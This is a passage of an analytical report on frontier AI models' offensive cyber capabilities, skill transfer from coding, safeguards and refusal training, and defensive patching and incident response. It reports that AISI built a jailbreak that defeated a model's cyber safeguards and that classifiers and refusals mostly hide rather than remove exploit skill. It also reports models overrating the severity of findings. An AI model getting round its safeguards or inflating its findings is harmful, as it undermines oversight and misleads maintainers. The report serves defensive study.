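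The best models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. These figures are for a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus, like AISI, found that models can complete longer tasks with a larger token budget, though the two used mostly different tasks.

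| Study | Success rate | Tokens per task | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | Not given | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | Not given | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2 million | 3.1 to 3.2 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | about 2 hours | Not given |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 80% | 50 million | about 14 hours | about 60% faster growth than at 2.5 million |

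The horizons in the table are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks, budgets and success rates. For example, the rise from six minutes to more than three hours doesn't mean that models improved 32-fold in eight months. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 would correspond to a little over an hour in June 2025. Much of the gap between that figure and six minutes probably comes from the new tasks and human times.

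Estimates of the doubling time agree much better than estimates of the horizons themselves. Before Mythos Preview, cyber horizons were probably doubling about every five or six months at small token budgets, and AISI's November estimate of eight months now looks too long. The evidence for faster growth since then is weaker, because it comes from two models that AISI's suite could barely measure and from an estimate that depends on the fitting method.

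### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A person might need all day to find one missing check in 50,000 lines of code that a model can read in minutes. An agent might spend hours attacking a decoy server that a person would recognise at a glance. AISI accepts that models fail some tasks that are quick for people and easily complete others that people find hard. It also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which would be surprising if a single scale of difficulty explained all the results.

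A time horizon requires only that models succeed less often, on average, on tasks that take people longer, so human time doesn't have to predict success on each task. AISI's token results give some independent support for this pattern. Models use more tokens, a measure of how much work they do, on tasks that take people longer, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest. The link between human time and tokens is loose, and AISI has tested it only on security and software tasks. The results also exclude tasks that no model has solved, where human time may be a worse guide.

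The human times can also be wrong. Peters's first study used "first blood" times, the fastest solution by any team in a competition. Peters later agreed that a typical expert would need longer, which may be one reason for the low six-minute horizon. METR's software timings have a similar bias. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR recruits skilled people and pays a bonus for being faster than everyone else who tries the task.

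Errors of this kind affect the horizon more than the growth rate. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is halved too, and the doubling time is unchanged. But if only the times for long tasks are wrong, the doubling time will also be wrong. For example, if experts overestimate the time for tasks of eight hours or more but judge short tasks correctly, the newest models, which solve the long tasks, will seem to have improved more than they have. This is a particular risk for AISI, whose longest tasks have the fewest human timings.

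Researchers could instead rank tasks by how often models solve them, as McFadyen and colleagues did in part of their analysis. This would be a closer measure of difficulty for machines, but the ranking would change with the choice of models and wouldn't show how a model might do on a job outside the benchmark. METR (2026) argues that comparisons with people help researchers generalise to new tasks, but adds that many such comparisons stop being useful as models get very good. A company can more easily picture an attacker with a day of expert labour than one with a certain rank on a list of puzzles. That picture is accurate only if the company's network resembles the tasks in the suite, and AISI's narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

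## Whether general skill brings cyber skill with it

The length of cyber task that models can complete has grown about as fast as the length of ordinary software task. One explanation is that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into systems. If so, a company that sells coding agents can't simply leave the hacking out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

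1. Cyber tasks consist largely of reading code, running commands and planning.
2. Training that improves these abilities in general also improves them in security work.
3. No separate obstacle holds cyber work back.
4. Therefore, developers cannot greatly improve coding agents without also improving attack and defence.

Each premise may be true of some kinds of security work and false of others.

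### What security work consists of

Most of the tasks described so far fit the first premise. Models find flaws by reading code, build exploits by running programs and studying the results, and move through a network by planning over many hours. But Wang and colleagues stress that exploitation also takes precise reasoning about memory and the processor, which most programmers can ignore. A general model can still learn much of this from public manuals and research papers.

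Two models can also perform about equally well on one kind of cyber task and very differently on another. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.4 had an average success rate of 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 7.

Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6 and 104 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 also solved more tasks (15), so a newer model can score lower. Anthropic may have changed how it trained Opus 4.7 for security work, which would make this a poor test of whether general skill brings cyber skill. But the result shows that exploit scores depend on persistence as well as on understanding code.

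### Evidence that the skill carries over

AISI regards GPT-5.5's cyber gains as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. General progress could explain why two companies reached the same level at about the same time, but so could intensive security training at both.

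Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributes the model's cyber skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Claw Times. On Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. General scores rose at the same time. Anthropic (2026) reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks.

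*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* exaggerates Anthropic's statement, saying that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. The quoted words could be true even if the training data included security articles, records of past patches and debugging exercises, as long as nobody was trying to produce these particular abilities. Outsiders can't check even this narrower claim without knowing what the model was trained on.

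The growth rates for software and cyber tasks are less useful as evidence than they look, because each trend rests on so few models that the two rates are hard to tell apart. AISI estimates from METR's results that the 80% time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Before Mythos Preview, its own estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks was 4.7 months. At these rates, the software horizon would grow about 7.2-fold in a year and the cyber horizon about 5.9-fold.

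However, both series rise with time, and any two steadily rising series will look related. Suppose a company has one team training its models to program and another training them to hack, and the models' horizon in each skill doubles every four and a half months. The trends would match even if neither team's work helped the other's. The match may also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, since higher limits help recent models more than older ones.

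Checking whether the same models stand out in both series would be more informative. If general skill carries over, a model that is unusually good at software for its release date should also be unusually good at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was far above AISI's cyber trend, but adding it to METR's software series only shortens the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months. One model can't change a fitted trend much, so this is only weak evidence that its cyber skill rose more than its software skill.

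A developer could test the second premise directly by making two copies of a model and training one of them further in ordinary programming, with all security problems removed. If that copy then did better than the other on cyber tests, the improvement must have carried over from programming. Comparing models of equal general skill but different amounts of cyber training would show how much the cyber training adds. OpenAI's products come fairly close to allowing this comparison.

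### General and cyber versions of the same model

OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber on GPT-6 Astra. It gave the cyber models extra training in security work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports the cyber models' ExploitGym scores, which can be compared with the scores OpenAI published for the general models.

| Generation | General model | Cyber version | Difference |
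|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |
| Gain between generations | 12.1 points | 16.4 points | |

Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score twice as much as giving Astra cyber training did, and nearly seven times as much as giving Sol cyber training did. A better general model appears to matter more than specialised training.

The general models' scores were published at Astra's launch in September, and the cyber versions' at GPT-6 Cyber's launch in November. OpenAI's published figures don't show that the tasks, token limits and number of attempts were the same. The company's system card for Astra also warns that its figures for older models may differ from those published when they launched. The gains between generations are therefore more reliable than the differences between general and cyber versions, because each gain compares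 two scores published together. A difference of 1.8 points could easily come from a change in the test, or from chance.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, so the cyber version is probably better at this kind of task. But OpenAI also says the cyber version tends to reason longer and use more tokens, which could explain part of its lead.

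Refusals could distort the comparison too. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of them and Sol 1.5%. OpenAI removes the separate safeguards around the model for approved defenders, but Sol completed only 2.0% with that access because its training still led it to refuse.

Sol scored 30.3% on ExploitGym, so it can't have refused nearly that often there, but it may still have refused some tasks. In the benchmark's first version, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of 898 tasks, or 4%. If Sol also refused 4%, and would have solved those tasks as often as the others, its score without refusals would be about 31.6%. Only half a point of the 1.8-point gain from cyber training would then come from greater skill, and the rest would come from greater willingness to attempt the tasks.

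The same refusal rate would explain 1.8 points of the 6.1-point gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Refusals would explain the whole gap only if Astra had refused about 13% of the tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Some of the gain is therefore probably due to skill, although the claim isn't specific to ExploitGym.

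Better instruction-following may also have helped. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and ExploitGym rejects exploits that use a flaw other than the assigned one. A model that follows instructions more closely could therefore score higher without being better at building exploits.

Cyber training doesn't improve results on every test. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than Sol, a general model, on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6 Cyber's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6 Cyber also trailed Sol on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Newer general models can also overtake older specialised ones, as Sol did with GPT-5.5 Cyber on the test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

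This may have happened again in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI describing those two general models as the most capable it has released for cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November. If its description took that model into account, GPT-6 Cyber was ahead of the company's general models for only weeks.

None of this shows that general training alone produced the gains. The Astra system card mentions training on diverse data and reinforcement learning, but not how much of either involved security. If OpenAI used more security tasks to train Astra than it used for Sol, some of the 12.1 points came from cyber training. The comparison supports the claim that OpenAI's better general models have also been better at exploitation, but not the argument's stronger conclusion that developers cannot improve general ability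 and exploitation skill separately.

### Evasion

The third premise is weakest for evasion, which means getting past the tools and people that try to detect an intruder. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol 51%, even though Astra did much better than Sol on most other kinds of cyber task. Whatever made Astra better at finding flaws and building exploits seems to have done little to help it avoid detection.

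Astra has some skill at evasion. The two challenges it never solved in that set must both have been about evasion, because it never failed in the other two areas. It solved every other evasion challenge at least once, but not reliably.

A lack of feedback may be part of the reason. When an exploit fails, the program usually crashes or prints an error that the agent can learn from. But the alert goes to the defenders when an agent gives itself away, and the agent may find out only when they cut off its access, or never. Ordinary programming also offers little practice at evasion, since programmers seldom need to hide what their code is doing.

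However, this evidence is thin, because the evasion scores come from a few challenges and a single comparison between two models. Some of those challenges may be close to impossible. Trained refusals could also lower the scores, because hiding from defenders looks less like legitimate work than looking for bugs does. But if better models keep making so little progress on evasion, the argument will apply mainly to finding flaws, building exploits and moving through unmonitored networks. Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no security team to respond, fits this narrower version.

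### Removing a skill or hiding it

Most methods developers use to make a capable coding model less useful to attackers leave its cyber skill in place. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers to detect cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 and routes them to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, tested without these safeguards, is far better than both at developing exploits. A low score for Fable 5 is weak evidence of what the model could do if the classifiers failed.

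Wang and colleagues measured the same effect on GPT-5.5. With OpenAI's default safeguards on, the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the safeguards blocked it before it had used any tools. With the safeguards off, it solved 120 tasks. AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, so someone able to get round the safeguards could still use the model's cyber skill.

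Refusal training changes the model itself, but it too seems mostly to hide the skill. Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests, yet OpenAI turned it into a model that completes 95% of them. On ExploitGym, where refusals were evidently much rarer, Sol was at most a couple of points behind GPT-5.6 Cyber. It should have been far behind if refusal training had removed the ability.

Leaving security material out of the training data might remove more. A model that had never read about browser sandboxes or Windows login protocols would have to work out how they behave. But removing all the knowledge that attackers use would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. To repair the image library from the first example, a model has to notice the same missing size check that an attacker would. An agent with internet access could also look up some of what its training left out, and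 people with an open-weight model could train it on the missing material themselves.

A developer could measure how far coding and cyber skills can be separated by training two models in the same way, except for leaving security material out of one model's training data, and then giving both a small amount of security training. If the model trained without the earlier material quickly caught up, leaving it out would have done little more than delay the skill. If that model remained much worse at cyber tasks but programmed just as well, developers would have a way to improve coding agents without improving attack to the same degree, though those agents would probably also be less useful to defenders.

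## Defence: from a reported flaw to an installed fix

An agent that can find and exploit a flaw can often write the fix too, but the fix protects a machine only once it is installed there. Someone has to confirm the report, rank it against the others, write and check a patch, release it and install it. For years, finding flaws was the hard part. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which describes the company's programme for defenders, the bottleneck is now patching them.

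### Confirming and ranking reports

The maintainers of the image library start by reproducing the crash. If the report includes the damaged picture, an agent can do this by building the library and opening the file. It can also search earlier reports for duplicates. It is harder to tell whether the crash matters, because it may happen only with settings that no real product uses, and usually only the maintainers know whether it does.

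At the start of 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, was still complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. In November he received a much better batch, after curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October. Anthropic scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves the maintainers to check the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

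The first scan produced 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, and three weren't bugs at all. The last report was wrong, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. That share would have been higher a year earlier, because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as one. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also complains that AI reports are always too long, even for simple issues, and tend to describe problems no user has ever run into.

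By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because the code can't normally be reached. The fair comparison is therefore with curl's 91%, which is nearly the same. The models are now good at finding real mistakes but much less good at telling which ones matter.

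Severity ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, were that serious. Reviewers had agreed with the model far more often in April, but on a much smaller sample. A team that accepted the model's ratings would treat all of these findings as urgent, though more than a third weren't.

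### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI had a similar experience when it looked for mistakes in its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which staff used several leading models to examine the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. They worked on a staging version, a separate copy with no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

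First they asked a coding agent to review the source code. This took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports rated high or critical. Many of the problems were less serious than their ratings. Some were deliberate design choices by AISI, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time despite its easy setup.

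The staff also let models act on the running platform, either alone or with a security researcher approving each action. Both approaches found a previously unknown misconfiguration. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They also had less to dispute than with the source-code reports, because the agent had carried out the attack.

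One model found the five-step path using under £150 of tokens, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. These figures exclude two weeks of work by engineers and security staff, who built the test, checked the findings and fixed the flaws. A basic commercial alerting system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour.

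### Writing the patch

DARPA, the American military research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the organisers of the final planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and that the teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws, or 86%. They patched 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. These shares combine all the teams' results, so anyone running only one system should expect lower ones.

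The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's often-quoted cost of about $152 is for one successful task, which could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw exists or an assessment of someone else's report. Getting from an unknown flaw to a patch usually takes at least two such tasks. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. One defender would pay less, because that total covers seven teams doing much the same work.

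The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They produced 11 patches for these, all in Java. After the contest, DARPA offered the teams bonuses for work on important software and tracked how they dealt with its maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Google DeepMind built its agent CodeMender mainly to repair flaws. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that in its first six months CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the process. When OSS-Fuzz makes a program crash, it passes the details and the source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible explanations in parallel before it writes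 a patch. CodeMender then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its tests. According to SecurityWeek, it also uses a language model to check the new code against the old for unintended changes.

A Google engineer still reads every patch before the maintainers see it, though Google calls this a temporary measure. The service covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs, where a fuzzer can show that the flaw is real. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took up more of their time than they saved.

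OpenAI released its repair agent, then called Aardvark and running on GPT-5, to a small group of testers in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and built it into its coding agent (update to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*). During 30 days of testing, it scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026).

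By June it had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 code bases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had counted over 500,000 as fixed. The human-reviewed figure is better evidence because a person looked at each finding. The larger figure could include many trivial findings, and some findings may have disappeared only because a developer rewrote or deleted the code for other reasons.

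Maintainers' accounts suggest that a proposed patch is often only a start. Some of the patches Anthropic sent with its curl reports were almost exactly right, but curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg says that more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he published his account.

### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

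Suppose an agent adds the missing size check to the image library's function for opening pictures. The damaged file no longer crashes the program, and all the existing tests pass. But the library's function for making thumbnails copies pictures in the same way and still has no check. An attacker can still exploit the flaw by sending a picture that the messaging app displays as a thumbnail.

The agent might also write a check that uses the wrong number. Suppose each pixel takes one byte, and a file lists its picture as 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high. The product is slightly more than a 32-bit number can hold. If the program uses a 32-bit number to calculate how much memory it needs, the count restarts from zero and the program sets aside only 65,536 bytes. If the check uses the correct product, about 4.3 billion, it will accept a picture of a million bytes, which still runs far past the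 end of the memory. The check should use the amount of memory the program set aside. Tests with ordinary photographs would never reveal this mistake.

Other patches remove the flaw but break something else. If the agent makes the library refuse every picture larger than ten megabytes, the crash may disappear and the small test images will still open, but the app will stop working for a photographer who sends large files.

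All three patches could pass the usual checks, because those checks cover only the damaged file and the cases somebody thought of earlier. Maintainers can go beyond these cases by fuzzing the patched program, searching the rest of the code for the same mistake, or running the old and new versions on thousands of ordinary files and comparing the results. In a programme called Patch the Planet, OpenAI pays security researchers to do this kind of work with open-source maintainers. In the first five days, the participants merged dozens of patches and built reusable tools for all three methods.

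Fixes for logic errors are harder to test. An agent could repair the website that showed customers each other's invoices by letting only the customer named on an invoice open it. That fixes the flaw, but it may lock out the customer's accountant. No crash or error message would show whether the accountant should have access, so someone who knows the business has to decide.

Even thorough testing therefore lets some wrong patches through. Suppose agents write 100 patches, 80 of them correct, and the tests catch 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Five of the 85 patches that pass, or about 6%, are still wrong. A human reviewer may catch these if they know what the code is supposed to do, which is how curl's maintainers recognised the suggestion that would have created a vulnerability.

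### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to get important software repaired before models like Mythos Preview became widely available. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic expanded the project to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

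The partners mostly repair their own products, and few have published how many of the flaws they have fixed. The public record is better for Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
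| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of all possible flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Some of these unreviewed reports are probably false alarms. The outside firms had confirmed more flaws than they and Anthropic had written up and sent.

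In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Recent reports still explain part of the gap between reported and patched flaws in November, because Anthropic's public ledger of findings had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in the previous eight weeks.

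*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that growth. It is a critical analysis by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's total of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the vulnerability report, which may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, so the ledger is probably out of date. Even by Anthropic's total, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

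In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches in the first results odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic can't publish those details without exposing users of software that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic's digital fingerprints of the findings don't help outsiders judge how serious the unpatched flaws are.

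VulnCheck also counts more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first. Duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they suggest that several groups can now find the same flaws, and some of the people searching may be attackers.

Organisations that own their code and employ people to maintain it have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 serious flaws in the browser and proposed patches for some of them. Users of Claude Security, which lets companies scan their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with the less capable Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of reporting flaws to volunteers and waiting.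 The number of patches therefore depends at least as much on who fixes the flaws as on which model finds them.

### Why the queue grows

When agents find flaws faster than people can fix them, a backlog builds up. Suppose a group of projects confirms 50 flaws a week and can fix 20. The backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 780 after 26 weeks. If the maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw that arrives then will wait 39 weeks.

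Now suppose that each flaw takes ten hours of human work: three to confirm it, four to write the patch and three to review and release it. The maintainers have 200 hours a week. If agents write all the patches perfectly, each flaw still takes six hours, and the maintainers can fix about 33 a week. The queue still grows, but more slowly. To keep up with 50 a week, the maintainers could spend at most four hours on each flaw, so agents would also have to do some of the confirming or reviewing.

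| New flaws per week | Fixed per week | Waiting after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 780 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,080 |
| 50 | 33 | about 430 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the rate of discovery without adding people makes the queue almost three times as long. But a long queue isn't always dangerous. If only five of the 50 weekly flaws are serious, and the maintainers can tell which five, they can fix those at once and leave the others. This is why mistaken severity ratings do so much harm. The queue would shrink if agents ran out of flaws to find, but nobody knows how many remain in most programs.

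Open-source maintainers have little spare capacity. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of the projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. The company says it now plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

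curl's maintainers went further and accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and earlier posts, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, and caught up on features and code they had neglected because reports took up so much of their time. He thought it unlikely that the pause had put users at risk, though he couldn't yet be sure. In October curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones at the same time.

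### What a patch shows an attacker

Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program. In the image library, the only difference is the new size check, and an attacker who sees it can guess that older versions fail when the picture is too large. Patches to closed-source software reveal less, but attackers can compare the compiled programs, and language models can help them understand the differences.

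Mythos Preview produced 18 complete exploits on ExploitBench, where agents see the patch. This gives some idea of how well models can turn a patch into an exploit. But some of those flaws may have been described in the model's training data, so it could succeed less often with a newly released patch.

Maintainers can limit what they reveal before a fix is released. Stenberg announced a week ahead that curl's October release would fix a serious flaw, but withheld the details until it came out. He planned to privately warn paying customers and the makers of Linux distributions so that they could prepare their updates.

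Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw's severity is high or critical, and after 45 days otherwise, instead of after 90 days. It will share them sooner if a patch comes out first. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds that maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and that the deadline drops to seven days if attackers are actively using the flaw. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

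Shorter deadlines give attackers less time to find the same flaw while users have no fix, but they also give overworked maintainers less time to write one. If a patch takes two weeks, a team that starts at once can easily meet a 30-day deadline, but a team with a 39-week queue cannot. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with each project before sending it many reports.

Attackers ignore most disclosed flaws, and the NCSC's estimate that they usually exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure applies only to those they use. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. That count will probably rise, since many of these flaws are new and victims often discover attacks late. Still, the low count suggests that defenders should first install fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

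### Installing the fix

Installing a patch can take far longer than writing one. In August 2025 Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the American government's health research agency, said that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes these figures, which predate the recent rise in AI-discovered flaws.

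Suppose maintainers need 14 days to write a patch and a company needs 75 more to install it. An agent that writes the patch in under an hour cuts the total from 89 days to about 75. The company is still exposed for 75 days after the patch becomes public, when attackers can most easily learn how the flaw works. Installing patches faster would help this company much more than writing them faster.

Agents can help here too, for example by listing which machines run the old version and trying the update on a test copy. But an organisation usually needs a person to decide when a payment system or a hospital ward's computers can be restarted, and to take responsibility if the update breaks something.

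Sometimes the organisation that runs the software can't install a fix. Stenberg describes a meeting with staff from a large American power company, whose scanner had found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. They asked him to help update it, but he had to refuse. Thousands of Windows applications use the library, and many include their own copy. Whoever built the copy the scanner found has to replace it, because a version built differently will probably crash the application. He advised the company to find out which application was using it.

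That may not help if the application's maker has closed down or stopped supporting it. Old industrial and medical equipment has the same problem because it may run unmaintained software on machines that are expensive to replace. An agent can still find flaws in such a system, but they will remain as long as the system is in use.

After AISI's tests of the Astra models, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Few organisations that now take 60 days could install every update that quickly, and those that tried would have little time for testing. But organisations can often reduce the danger within hours by other means, such as switching off the faulty feature or disconnecting the system from the internet until the update is ready.

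Haigh also recommends removing internet access from every system that doesn't need it, and taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. A system without internet access is still vulnerable to an attacker already inside the network. Some old systems do work that an organisation can't stop, so they have to stay connected, and their owners need to restrict which machines can reach them and watch the remaining traffic.

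## Defence: detecting and stopping an intrusion

Companies can't patch every flaw before an attacker uses it, so they also have to notice intruders and stop them. An agent gets much less feedback on this work than on finding flaws. It can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a login to the customer database at 3 a.m. could come from an intruder or from an administrator fixing a fault, and the logs may look the same. If the agent wrongly dismisses the login, it may not find out until the stolen records appear for sale weeks later. If it cuts off the database because of a legitimate login, the company can't take orders.

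*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) points out that an investigation also has a less clear goal than a capture-the-flag task. An investigator has to work out who was involved, where the incident happened and how it unfolded, not just recover one hidden string.

### The work of a security operations centre

Defenders start by sorting the alerts that monitoring software raises when something looks unusual. Many are false alarms. An AI agent can often sort them just by reading, for example by explaining what a suspicious command would do. This mostly requires understanding code, plus a few simple lookups.

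An AI agent needs tools to investigate an alert. If the alert is about a 3 a.m. login, the agent searches the logs to find which machine the login came from and what the account did next, and each result leads to another search. If the intruder has been in the network for weeks, the agent also has to keep track of a long investigation.

Containing an intrusion takes only short, simple commands, but the agent needs enough information about the company to predict what will break if it cuts off a machine or an account.

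Recovering from an intrusion requires coding, tool use and long autonomous work. The agent has to read the scripts the intruder left behind, run commands on many machines and keep track of which ones it has cleaned. If it misses one hidden way back in, the intruder can return.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses of AI for defenders: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The evidence on the last two is much thinner than on attack. Jajodia and colleagues say this is partly because companies keep records of real incidents private, building realistic ones takes a lot of expertise, and there are no dedicated competitions from which researchers can collect ready-made tasks.

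### Answering questions about recorded incidents

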